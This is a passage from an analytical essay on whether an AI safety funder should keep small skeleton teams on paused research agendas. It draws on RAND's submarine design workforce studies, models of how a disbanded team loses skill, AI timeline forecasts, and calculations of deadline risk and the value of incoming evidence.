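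The United States had never rebuilt a submarine design workforce after a gap, so the simulation could not be compared with an American outcome. The nearest precedent was the United Kingdom, which let its design staff disperse between the Vanguard and Astute submarines. By 2005 the Astute programme was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget. Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, advised the British government to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen when demand was low.

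The Astute case is weaker evidence than it looks. The British government was moving responsibility for design to private industry at the same time, which could have caused trouble without any gap. The design cost of the American Seawolf grew by 212 percent, compared with 112 percent for Astute, even though no gap preceded Seawolf.

The simulation may also understate the harm of letting people go. It assumes that the yards can always find suitable recruits, however much their workforce shrinks. RAND warned that good people might leave a shrinking industry early, and that graduates might avoid one with unstable jobs. An AI safety funder that closes agendas abruptly could have the same problems, including when recruiting for agendas it still supports.

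#### Working slowly instead of stopping

RAND preferred a third option. It advised the Navy to consider starting the next design in 2009 and spreading it over 20 years, which would roughly halve the peak staff. If the total work did not grow, this would cost 17 percent less than the best core at Electric Boat and 22 percent less at Newport News. The drawbacks were five more years of overheads and a greater risk that the design would be out of date when the submarine entered service.

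For the hypothetical agenda, this would mean paying six researchers for six years instead of twelve for three. The funder would have neither idle staff nor a team to rebuild. But it would commit to the work before learning whether the method succeeds, which gives up much of the benefit of waiting. Working slowly therefore suits an agenda that has become less urgent better than one whose method the funder doubts.

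### Finding work for the people who stay

Paying designers through a gap preserves their skills only if they have something suitable to design. RAND considered five sources of work and found problems with all of them.

Upgrades to the current class of submarine were the most obvious choice, but they usually involve propulsion, combat systems and separate parts of the hull, and rarely the basic hull shape or mechanical layout. A major upgrade of one Seawolf submarine had brought the Navy's own hull and machinery specialists only $3 million to $5 million a year. Keeping those specialists through the gap would cost $30 million to $35 million a year beyond what other projects paid for.

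Designing submarines that nobody intends to build would exercise different skills, and Germany funds a new submarine design every six years on this principle. But these projects typically employ only 25 to 50 people, who never find out through construction or testing whether their ideas worked. Conventional submarines for export had few likely buyers. Surface ship projects were due to end before the next submarine design began, and working with allies would help only if the two countries' projects happened at different times.

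Related work does not fully preserve a team's skills, even when there is enough of it. Both shipyards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their proficiency in designing new ones. RAND therefore did not count support staff as mentors when it simulated rebuilding a team.

A skeleton team in AI safety could easily drift into support work. Its members might maintain old software, answer questions and help on neighbouring projects without ever choosing a research question or designing an experiment. They would keep their jobs and contacts but lose the judgement the funder was paying for. Their time would be better spent on a series of small but complete projects, each running from a question to a published result. They could also test their ideas on real AI models, unlike submarine designers whose designs are never built.

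### When three researchers are too few

The submarine cores are large compared with the teams they are meant to restart. A design that takes 15,000 to 20,000 person-years over 15 years needs an average of 1,000 to 1,300 people, so a core of 800 is 60 to 80 percent of the average team. The same share of a twelve-person agenda would be seven to ten researchers. This overstates what an agenda needs, because many people in the core had other paid work and the simulation assumed that the next project was certain, but it is still a reason to doubt that three people can restart the team.

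An appendix to the RAND study contains a simpler example. A ten-year project needs 100 workers at its peak. Staff can grow by at most 25 percent a year, and 3 percent leave each year, not counting retirements. Newcomers start at half productivity and reach full productivity in their eighth year. The figures below exclude the cost of keeping people through the gap.

| Share of peak staff kept through the gap | Cost of the later project | Duration of the later project |
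|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 50 percent | 1.09 | 1.0 |
| 25 percent | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| 10 percent | 1.20 | 1.7 |

In the hypothetical example, the main danger of keeping too few people is delay. The funder keeps a quarter of the team, which makes the later project 15 percent more expensive and 20 percent longer than if the funder kept everyone. Keeping only a tenth adds little more to the cost but makes the project 70 percent longer.

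The delay comes from the limit on growth. A team of three researchers would take about six years to reach twelve if it grew 25 percent a year, about three and a half years at 50 percent, and two years if it doubled annually. RAND found that once staff could grow by more than 50 percent a year, the length of the project hardly depended on how many people the yard had kept.

Small teams may be able to grow that fast. RAND also surveyed firms that design submarine components, most often with design staffs of one to twenty people. About two-thirds expected to need a year or less to build up for a new submarine. Most of them already had enough staff and other business to support them, so their answers are weak evidence about rebuilding from nothing. But they suggest that a small research group in an active field could be rebuilt faster than a shipyard. For such a group, keeping three researchers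 would mostly save money and preserve experience, and would have less effect on rebuilding time.

#### What three people save in training

The earlier example assumed that keeping three researchers reduces re-entry cost from $15 million to $3 million. We can test this assumption with the appendix's learning curve, on which a newcomer loses about 1.3 years of output during a three-year programme. At $0.5 million per researcher per year, the lost output is worth about $0.64 million per newcomer, or $7.7 million for twelve.

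If the funder has kept three experienced people, it needs only nine newcomers and saves the training of three, worth $1.9 million. Any further saving on training depends on how well those three teach the newcomers. If they bring the newcomers to full productivity after one year, the total loss falls to about $2.3 million and the saving rises to $5.5 million. The other $6.5 million of the assumed saving would have to come from recruitment, reputation and not having to repeat old work.

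A funder should choose people who can teach and want to, even if they are not the agenda's best researchers. It should also choose people of different ages. RAND advised shipyards to keep junior and mid-career staff as well as the most experienced, some of whom would retire before the next design began.

#### What happens when one of them leaves

A team of three is also vulnerable to departures. If each member has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year and the funder does not replace anyone, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one will have left after five years, but only a 7 percent chance that all three will have.

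Three researchers are therefore enough if any one of them could restart the agenda, but too few if each holds a different essential skill. RAND's cores covered 16 categories of skill, with at least ten people in each. A funder can do something similar on a small scale by listing the agenda's essential skills and checking that at least two people have each one. If three people can't cover the list this way, the team may fail to preserve the agenda however carefully the funder chooses its members. The funder should then keep a larger team, narrow the agenda, or save the money and rely on records.

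### How quickly a disbanded team loses its ability

On the day after a closure, the funder could probably rehire most of the team and continue. Ten years later it would be starting almost from nothing. A simple way to represent this is to let the difference in re-entry cost between a closed team and a kept team grow with time:

G × (1 − e^(−δt))

Here t is the number of years since the closure, G is the long-run difference, and δ is the rate of forgetting. The difference reaches half of G after about 0.69/δ years.

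| Speed of forgetting, δ | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 percent of G | 26 percent | 39 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.5 | 39 percent | 78 percent | 92 percent | 99 percent |
| 2.0 | 86 percent | nearly all | nearly all | nearly all |

The speed matters because the original example applied the full $12 million difference after one year. If $12 million is the eventual difference and δ is 0.5, the difference after one year is $4.7 million. With a 20 percent chance of reopening, avoiding that cost is worth $0.9 million, less than the $1.5 million the skeleton team costs. The skeleton team would be worthwhile for a one-year pause only if δ were about 1 or more, meaning that over 60 percent of the eventual loss occurred within the first year.

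A long pause makes a skeleton team harder to justify. The funder pays its salaries every year, but the difference in re-entry cost between a closed team and a skeleton team levels off as the closed team has less knowledge left to lose.

The formula is a simplification, since the things that a team must replace on re-entry are lost at different speeds. Data can vanish within weeks if nobody takes over the account that stores them. Former members may be easy to rehire for a year or two, then hard once they have settled into other jobs. An exponential curve, which is steepest at the start, describes the loss of data better than the loss of people. Good records made before the closure would reduce G as well as δ.

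#### Evidence from aircraft, ships and oil rigs

When production stops, manufacturers forget some of what they have learned but keep much of it. RAND reports an earlier study of 11 aircraft programmes that had stopped and restarted. The first aircraft after a restart took more hours to build than the last one before the stop, but fewer than the programme's first aircraft. Manufacturers delivered it 10 to 40 months after the restart.

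Research might do better or worse than this. RAND expected designers to lose less than production workers from a gap because every new design is different, so there is less routine efficiency to lose. But production skills take three or four years to mature, while some design specialties may take decades. Research resembles design in both respects.

*Reactivation of idled resources in uncertain environments* cites Benkard's work on aircraft production and Thompson's on wartime Liberty ships as evidence that workers on idle projects forget their skills and routines. It also cites Kellogg's finding that an interruption can reduce oil drillers' productivity even after output has recovered. But factory workers forget procedures they used to repeat every day, and researchers' work is much less repetitive, so even a precise estimate of how fast shipyard workers forget could be badly wrong for a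 research team.

The draft examines when firms restart idle drilling rigs, using data on Texas from 2010 to 2022. Firms were less likely to restart a rig when demand was uncertain, as option theory predicts. This effect was weaker for firms that drilled unusually fast, which the draft attributes to their fear of losing superior skills. The effect was stronger for firms that had often restarted rigs before, perhaps because they had learned to restart cheaply, which would let them wait.

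The evidence about fast drillers is thin. When uncertainty was high rather than low, the chance of restarting a rig within 20 months fell from about 20 percent to 10 percent among fast drillers and from about 18 percent to 8 percent among slow drillers. Both drops are ten percentage points, so there is little sign that fast drillers respond differently to uncertainty. The draft still has blanks for its sample sizes, and some of the significance levels in its text differ from those in its table. It also infers a fear of forgetting from the firms' decisions rather than measuring forgetting directly, and fast drillers could also restart sooner because customers prefer them.

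Its point about practice is plausible on other grounds. A funder that had reopened several agendas would know which records people used and which former members returned, so it could leave an agenda dormant with more confidence than a funder doing so for the first time.

The draft also points out that restarting is easier when rivals have recently laid off their crews, because experienced workers are looking for jobs. A research funder may face the reverse, because the result that persuades it to reopen an agenda will often be public, and other organisations may start hiring the same specialists at the same time. Recruitment could then be most expensive when the funder needs it, which would make a skeleton team worth more than an estimate based on average hiring costs.

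### AI research agents and the cost of starting again

AI research agents can write code, run experiments and analyse the results with limited supervision. They could reduce re-entry cost by repairing old software, repeating past experiments and explaining a large archive to new staff. A funder who expected them to do this well would have less reason to keep a skeleton team, because a closed agenda has more to rebuild than one kept going by a skeleton team, so the agents would reduce its re-entry cost by more.

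In the one-year example, suppose agents reduce the cost of starting afresh and the cost of expanding the skeleton team by the same percentage. Once that reduction exceeds 37.5 percent, the expected saving from keeping the team falls below its $1.5 million carrying cost, and closing it becomes the better choice.

Forgetting makes a closed team more expensive to rebuild each year, but agents may also become more capable during the pause, which would lower that cost. If δ is 0.5 and agents reduce the cost of rebuilding by about a quarter each year, the advantage of a kept team peaks at 35 percent of G after about two years and falls to about 20 percent after five. These rates are invented, but they show that a longer pause does not necessarily make a skeleton team more valuable.

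The argument depends on what is scarce when an agenda restarts. If it is engineering labour, agents can replace much of what a disbanded team provided. If it is the judgement to choose a good question or notice that a result is wrong, agents could produce a great deal of work that nobody left at the funder can assess, and the people who understand the method would become more valuable. In the submarine simulation, a team can grow only as fast as experienced staff can teach newcomers. Agents would remove the limit on labour but leave a limit on checking, and a researcher who once supervised three newcomers might supervise many agents.

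The Texas drilling study weakly suggests that automation alone does not necessarily make restarting easier. Automated rigs needed two crew members or none on site, instead of the usual six to eight, but owners were not clearly more likely to restart them than to restart traditional rigs. The study was not designed to test this, and restarting a rig involves many costs besides its crew.

If agents prove good at reconstructing past work, dormant agendas will probably benefit most, because their records give the agents something to work from. But agents cannot recover an observation that nobody wrote down. A funder who plans to rely on agents should pay the departing researchers for a few extra weeks to record failed experiments, explain their choices and check that a stranger can run the code.

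## How the arrival date of advanced AI changes the value

Restarting a closed agenda takes extra time, which has so far mostly counted as an expense but can also make the work miss the deadline. The size of that risk depends on how far away the deadline is.

### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose a funder decides to reopen an agenda that has one year of work left. A skeleton team needs one year to grow back to full strength, while rebuilding a team for a closed agenda takes three. The time from the decision to the finished result is then a = 2 years with a skeleton team and b = 4 years if the agenda was closed.

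If the deadline hazard h is constant, the chance that the deadline has still not arrived after t years is e^(−ht). Having kept the skeleton team therefore raises the chance of finishing in time by

e^(−ha) − e^(−hb)

This is the chance that the deadline arrives between year a and year b. The work is late in both cases if the deadline arrives before year a, and in time in both cases if it arrives after year b.

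As h rises, the first term falls at the rate ae^(−ha) and the second at the rate be^(−hb). The gain is largest when these rates are equal, which happens when e^(h(b − a)) = b/a. Taking logarithms gives

h = ln(b/a)/(b − a)

With a = 2 and b = 4, the gain peaks at h = 0.35, which is a mean wait of 2.9 years. At that point, the skeleton team finishes in time in half of all cases and the closed agenda in a quarter, so the gain is 25 percentage points.

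| Mean wait for the deadline | In time with a skeleton team (2 years) | In time from closure (4 years) | Gain, in percentage points | Gain if the times are 4 and 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 percent | 2 percent | 12 | 2 |
| 2 years | 37 percent | 14 percent | 23 | 9 |
| 2.9 years | 50 percent | 25 percent | 25 | 13 |
| 5 years | 67 percent | 45 percent | 22 | 15 |
| 10 years | 82 percent | 67 percent | 15 | 12 |
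| 30 years | 94 percent | 88 percent | 6 | 6 |

Keeping a skeleton team gains little over closing the agenda when the mean wait for advanced AI is very short, because even the skeleton team usually finishes too late. It also gains little when the wait is very long, because the closed agenda usually finishes in time too. The gain hardly changes for mean waits between two and five years, so a funder who is confident the mean is in that range does not need a more exact forecast.

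The last column is closer to the hypothetical twelve-person agenda, which has three years of work left. The head start is still two years, but the peak gain is only 15 points because two years matter less in a six-year effort than in a four-year one. The peak gain depends only on the ratio b/a. A skeleton team therefore helps most when an agenda is nearly finished but would be slow to rebuild.

These figures are measured from the moment of reopening. Measured from today, a and b both grow by the time spent waiting for evidence that would justify reopening. If that evidence comes in one year, a and b become three and five years, and the peak gain falls from 25 points to 19.

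### Why more uncertainty does not always help

Greater volatility makes the right to wait more valuable in Dixit's model, but greater uncertainty about the deadline doesn't always make a skeleton team more valuable. Suppose the agenda would finish in year a with a skeleton team and in year b after closure. Uncertainty raises the team's value only if it makes a deadline between those years more likely. With a very late deadline, the agenda would finish either way, so keeping a skeleton team has no advantage over closure.

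If safety work takes two years with a skeleton team and four years without one, and the funder knows that advanced AI will arrive in exactly three years, the team determines whether the work is finished in time. If arrival is equally likely to be one or five years away, the average is still three years, but the team never makes a difference, because one year is too short even with it and five years is long enough without it.

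More uncertainty about the deadline can also make a skeleton team more valuable. The team gives no advantage if the deadline is certain to be five years away. If the deadline is equally likely to be three or seven years away, the average is still five, but there is a 50% chance that having the team changes the outcome.

A funder who is unsure of the hazard can easily overstate the value of a skeleton team by averaging the possible hazards before calculating the gain. Suppose it thinks hazards of 0.1 and 0.6 are equally likely (the higher one means a 45 percent chance that the deadline arrives within a year). The gains are 15 and 21 points, and the right method is to average them, which gives 18. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.35, for which the formula gives a gain of 25. This method always overstates the result if the hazards are all below twice the hazard at which the gain peaks, because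 the gain curve bends downwards in that range.

Each year that passes without the deadline arriving is also evidence for the lower hazard. After three such years, the chance that the higher hazard was correct falls from 50 to 18 percent, and the funder's average hazard falls from 0.35 to 0.19. But the funder's uncertainty about the date may not shrink. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told a reader that it expected its own uncertainty to fall on average as data arrived, but that later-looking timelines could make it less confident because they spread the probability over more years.

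### Too early or too slow

The skeleton team's value depends on the hazard when the agenda reopens, which may be very different from the hazard when the funder cut it back. The reason for the cut is some evidence of which way the hazard will have moved.

Some agendas lose priority because they seem premature. For example, a method for checking the plans of highly capable AI systems may have to wait until such systems exist. When they appear and the agenda reopens, the deadline is probably closer. If the mean time to the deadline was ten years when the funder cut the agenda back and is three years when it reopens, the gain from a skeleton team rises from 15 to 25 points. A funder that still used the ten-year figure would undervalue the team.

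Other agendas lose priority because they seem too slow. Suppose a theoretical programme needs six years of work, plus one year to rebuild from a skeleton team or three from closure. If the mean wait for advanced AI is three years, the programme has about a 10 percent chance of finishing in time even with the skeleton team. The funder will probably reopen it only if timelines lengthen, which would also leave more time to rebuild from nothing. Compared with closure, keeping the skeleton team raises the chance of finishing in time by about 7 percentage points at a mean wait of twenty years, and by at most 9 points, at a mean wait of eight years.

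All else being equal, a premature agenda is therefore a better candidate for a skeleton team, and a slow agenda is a better candidate for dormancy. The case for keeping a skeleton team on a premature agenda depends on a good trigger. If the funder waits for proof that AI systems are capable enough, and an average of only one year remains by then, the gain falls to 12 points.

Starting to rebuild earlier can also replace the skeleton team. If the funder can tell two years in advance when a premature agenda will become useful, it can start rebuilding a closed team then and have it ready on the same date as a skeleton team. This saves the carrying cost, but the funder wastes the money spent on rebuilding if the forecast is wrong.

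AI research agents could blur the distinction between slow and premature agendas. If they cut six years of theoretical work to one, a slow agenda might become worth reopening even when the deadline is close, and a two-year head start would then matter as much for it as for a premature agenda.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that the company would prefer, working alone, to the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive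 tasks.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has asked since 2020 when the "first general AI system" will be devised. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the rival site Manifold, a single system must meet several criteria, including reliably passing a two-hour conversational test in which judges try to tell it from a human.

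The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) when AI will be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates in its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, assume that such AI arrives before 2100.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
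|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | February 2025 | First general AI system | April 2030 (median) |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | First general AI system | June 2033 (median) |
| Metaculus, as saved by Longterm Wiki | March 2026 | First general AI system | September 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 (median) |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (median) |
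| Forecasting Research Institute experts | June 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2050 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | June 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2047 (median) |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably during 2027 |

Different definitions of advanced AI cannot fully explain why the forecasts disagree. The AI Futures Project gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, even though that milestone is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's.

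Forecasts can also shift by years while a funder is paying for the same skeleton team. The Metaculus median moved more than three years later between February and October 2025, then nine months earlier by March 2026. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, their single most likely year, although their medians were somewhat later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo did not expect even the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, until late 2029. He then moved that forecast more than a year earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

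In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported only slightly earlier dates. It extrapolated three trends: the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The group estimated that AI was progressing 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

Less than three months later, its forecasts changed sharply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4 percent. Lifland's median date for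 a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The new evidence is hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI published more detailed data and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Either company could be unusual, and the two results do not support a confident forecast for the industry.

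Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too much on tests with clear right answers. He cites data from OpenAI and Google showing that, in real research work, AI completes much shorter tasks than the forecasters' extrapolations imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* had predicted. This is good evidence that present systems are less useful than their scores suggest, but it covers only a few months.

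The blogger Zvi takes an intermediate view in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

Forecasters' track records are evidence against the latest arrival dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. However, forecasters who misjudge next year's test scores could still be right that the last few human advantages will take decades to disappear.

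### From forecasts to hazards

If an event has probability p of happening within t years, the matching constant hazard is −ln(1 − p)/t per year. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, which was about 1.14 years away at publication. This gives a hazard between 0.38 and 0.92 per year, or a mean wait between 2.6 and 1.1 years. The Metaculus median of September 2032 was 6.5 years away when Longterm Wiki saved it, which gives a hazard of 0.11 per year and a mean wait of 9.4 years.

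The highest of these hazards is more than eight times the lowest, but the skeleton team's gains vary much less. With finishing times of two and four years, the gain is 13 to 25 points across the AI Futures range and 16 points under the Metaculus forecast. These gains are similar because most of the AI Futures range is earlier than the arrival date at which the gain peaks, and the Metaculus forecast is later. A funder could therefore value the skeleton team similarly without deciding which forecast is right. If it accepted the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, the gain would be only about 5 points.

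A constant hazard fits the Metaculus forecast fairly well. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25 percent chance of arrival by October 2028 and a 75 percent chance by June 2045. The earlier date implies a hazard of about 10 percent a year, the median date 9 percent and the later date 7 percent. A constant hazard probably fits the AI Futures Project's forecast less well, because the project expects automated research to speed up further progress, which would make the hazard rise at first.

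The larger problem is that none of these milestones is the deadline. A safety funder needs to forecast something closer to the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Zvi distinguishes this point from the arrival of particular abilities. The point of no return could come before Top-Expert-Dominating AI if a less general system had already taken over AI research, or years later if companies kept the first such systems under control. AI developers also need time to adopt a safety method once it is ready, so a funder should add that time to both a and b.

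### Whether work for short timelines has more leverage

A funder that knew the hazard would still have to decide how much success is worth at different deadlines. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether an extra year of research achieves more if advanced AI arrives soon or late. They call this difference in impact leverage.

One argument for focusing on short timelines is that if advanced AI arrives soon, governments and other funders will have had little time to respond, so the danger will probably be greater and fewer others will be working to reduce it. Researchers can also study current systems that resemble the ones that will matter, and many already know people at the leading companies. On a longer timeline, others may solve the problem anyway, using methods nobody has thought of yet.

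Longer timelines give research time to accumulate. Funders can train people and build organisations, and researchers can build on earlier results. With more time, society may also be better prepared for other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power. That would make preventing an AI takeover more valuable. Very short timelines may leave too little time for any research to help. Zvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, and concludes that the world needs more time.

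Much of the disagreement depends on which resource is being considered. An experienced researcher can start useful work immediately, whereas turning a large sum of money into trained staff and working organisations takes years. Experts may therefore have more leverage if advanced AI arrives soon, while funders may have more if it arrives later.

For a skeleton team, leverage has to differ a lot between short and long timelines before it changes which one makes the team more valuable. Suppose the mean wait for advanced AI at reopening is either three years or fifteen, and the work takes two years with the team and four without it. The team raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points if the mean wait is three years and by 11 points if it is fifteen. Success on the longer timeline would have to be worth about 2.3 times as much before the team added more value there.

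Short timelines give safety work more leverage, which also raises the carrying cost of a skeleton team. The three people who know a premature agenda best may be the researchers who could do the most good on today's systems. If their work elsewhere would be worth much more than their salaries, the funder may do better to let the agenda go dormant and ask them to return when it reopens.

A funder also has to allow for being wrong about the date. Zvi criticises both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans with no fallback if 2027 passes without the crucial events. A funder who chose agendas entirely for a 2027 deadline would have little to expand in 2029, and keeping good records on the slower agendas is a cheap fallback.

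### Whether a slowdown would move the deadline

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If governments or companies did, advanced AI would arrive later, and the value of a skeleton team would change.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo and his team have also published a plan to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through global regulation, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. The companies' proposals are more modest. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 OpenAI suggested using a measure of how well its base models predict text to help pace development, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out what he wanted from AI legislation. A common measure could help companies verify an agreement, but it won't slow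 development until they accept a limit.

The effect of a pause depends on its length. Suppose the deadline cannot arrive during the pause, the hazard returns to its old level afterwards, and the funder reopens the agenda when the pause begins. With finishing times of two and four years, the skeleton team raises the chance of success by the following amounts.

| Length of the pause | Gain at a hazard of 0.6 | Gain at a hazard of 0.1 |
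|---|---|---|
| No pause | 21 points | 15 points |
| 1 year | 38 points | 16 points |
| 2 years | 70 points | 18 points |
| 3 years | 45 points | 10 points |
| 4 years or more | 0 | 0 |

A short pause can greatly increase the value of a skeleton team. A two-year pause gives the team just enough time to finish, while the closed agenda still needs two more years, during which advanced AI could arrive. At a hazard of 0.6, even a one-in-five chance of such a pause raises the expected gain from 21 to 31 points. A longer pause can remove the skeleton team's advantage, because four years is enough time for both to finish.

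The funder has to act quickly to benefit from a pause. If it reopens the agenda two years into a four-year pause, only two protected years remain, and the skeleton team is again worth 70 points. The hazard might also be higher after the pause than before it, for instance if companies kept buying chips in the meantime.

Slowing development without stopping it has a smaller effect. Halving the hazard from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the gain from 21 to 25 points, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the gain from 15 to 9. Slowing development therefore strengthens the case for a skeleton team if the deadline is very close and weakens it if the deadline is already far off.

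A ten-year delay in the arrival of advanced AI would matter most to the agendas that had seemed too slow to finish in time. The theoretical programme with six years of work left would take seven years with a skeleton team, or nine if it were closed and restarted, so it would finish within the delay either way. Good records and money for reopening would therefore matter more to its funder than keeping three researchers on salary.

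A collapse of the agreement after three years would leave the programme four years from completion if the funder had kept a skeleton team of three researchers, and six years if it had closed the team. At a hazard of 0.6, the chance of finishing in time would be 9 percent with the skeleton team and 3 percent after closure. Keeping the three researchers would therefore have been poor insurance against a collapse. The funder would be better protected by dividing the programme into stages that each produced a usable result.

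## How quickly evidence arrives and who produces it

A funder who keeps a skeleton team is paying to make a later decision with better information. If the information arrives after the last decision it could change, the money is wasted. If the results of the outside experiment in the one-year example had arrived after the three-year programme ended, they could not have saved the funder any of the $18 million.

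Huchzermeier and Loch (2001), in *Project Management Under Risk*, studied research projects whose managers can abandon the work or correct its course. Option theory usually implies that more uncertainty makes this flexibility more valuable. Huchzermeier and Loch found that more uncertainty can make flexibility less valuable if it resolves only after managers have made all their decisions.

Suppose developers will adopt a safety method only if it scores at least 80 on a test. At a review, the method is forecast to score 75, and extra spending would add ten points. If the forecast is exact, the extra spending raises the chance of success from 0 to 100 percent. But if the final score could differ from the forecast by up to 20 points either way, with every difference equally likely, the extra spending raises the chance only from 37.5 to 62.5 percent. The added uncertainty makes the option to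 spend more worth a quarter as much.

Variability can also make managers less likely to ever use their flexibility. In the earlier example, a wider spread of outcomes likewise made the funder less likely to reopen the agenda.

### Whether evidence arrives before the deadline

Suppose decisive evidence arrives at a constant rate λ and the deadline at a constant hazard h, independently of each other. In any short period, the chances of the two events are in the ratio λ to h, so the probability that the evidence comes first is

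λ/(λ + h)

If evidence arrives once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), it has an 83 percent chance of coming before the deadline when the hazard is 0.1, but only a 33 percent chance when the hazard is 1.

The agenda then needs time to finish. The table uses λ = 0.5 and the finishing times given earlier, which are two years if a skeleton team was kept and four years if the team was closed.

| Deadline hazard | Evidence comes first | Work also finishes in time, with a skeleton team | Work also finishes in time, from closure | Gain, in percentage points |
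|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83 percent | 68 percent | 56 percent | 12 |
| 0.35 | 59 percent | 29 percent | 15 percent | 15 |
| 1 | 33 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent | 4 |

Without the wait for evidence, the gain at a hazard of 0.35 was 25 points. The wait also raises the mean time to the deadline at which the team's gain peaks, from 2.9 years to about four.

Treating the arrival of evidence and the deadline as independent is a poor assumption for a premature agenda, which tends to reopen when the deadline is already closer. Suppose the hazard rate for the deadline is 0.1 until the evidence arrives and 0.35 afterwards. A skeleton team's chance of finishing in time then falls from 68 to 41 percent, but the gain from keeping the team rather than closing it rises from 12 to 21 percentage points.

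### Slow evidence, fast evidence and the cost of waiting

The funder pays the skeleton team until either the evidence or the deadline arrives, which takes 1/(λ + h) years on average. At λ = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the average wait is 20 months, and a team of three researchers paid $0.5 million each per year costs $2.5 million. If decisive evidence comes once a decade (λ = 0.1), the average wait is five years and the cost is $7.5 million.

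Suppose the evidence favours reopening with probability p, and the team then saves a fixed amount S in re-entry costs. The expected saving is pSλ/(λ + h), and the expected carrying cost is c/(λ + h), where c is the cost per year. The team therefore pays for itself if

λpS > c

The deadline hazard cancels out because an early deadline ends both the salaries and the chance of saving anything. With the earlier figures of 20 percent, $12 million and $1.5 million a year, λ has to exceed 0.625, which means decisive evidence has to arrive more than once every 1.6 years on average.

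S is not really fixed, because it grows as a closed team disperses. If it approaches G at the forgetting rate δ, the expected saving becomes

pGλδ/((λ + h)(λ + h + δ))

The table assumes a hazard of 0.1, an eventual difference of $12 million and fast forgetting (δ = 2, so 86 percent of the eventual loss occurs within a year).

| Average interval between decisive evidence | Expected salaries ($ million) | Expected saving on re-entry ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
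|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.5 | 1.1 | −6.4 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 6 months | 0.7 | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| 3 months | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| 1 month | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

When evidence arrives slowly, salaries accumulate while the saving from keeping the team levels off. When it arrives very quickly, the funder can still rehire most former members, so paying them to stay achieves little. A skeleton team does best when evidence takes a few months to arrive, and even then the gain is small. If forgetting is slower, at δ = 0.5, the team loses money at every evidence rate. These figures leave out the value of finishing sooner and of any research the team does while it waits, so a funder who keeps a team through years of slow evidence has to justify it on those grounds.

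### Evidence from outside and evidence that only work produces

The calculations so far assume that evidence arrives whatever the funder does, but some questions can be answered only by doing the research. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, showed that the two cases call for opposite decisions.

He called the first kind technical uncertainty, which is about how much time, effort and material a project will take. The firm can resolve it only by carrying out the project. In his example, the first phase costs $1 and has a 50 percent chance of completing the project. If it doesn't, a second phase costing another $4 will. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected total cost is $3, so the project appears to lose $0.20. But the firm can give up if the first phase isn't enough, and that option makes the project worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40. The firm should start immediately,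 because it would learn nothing by waiting.

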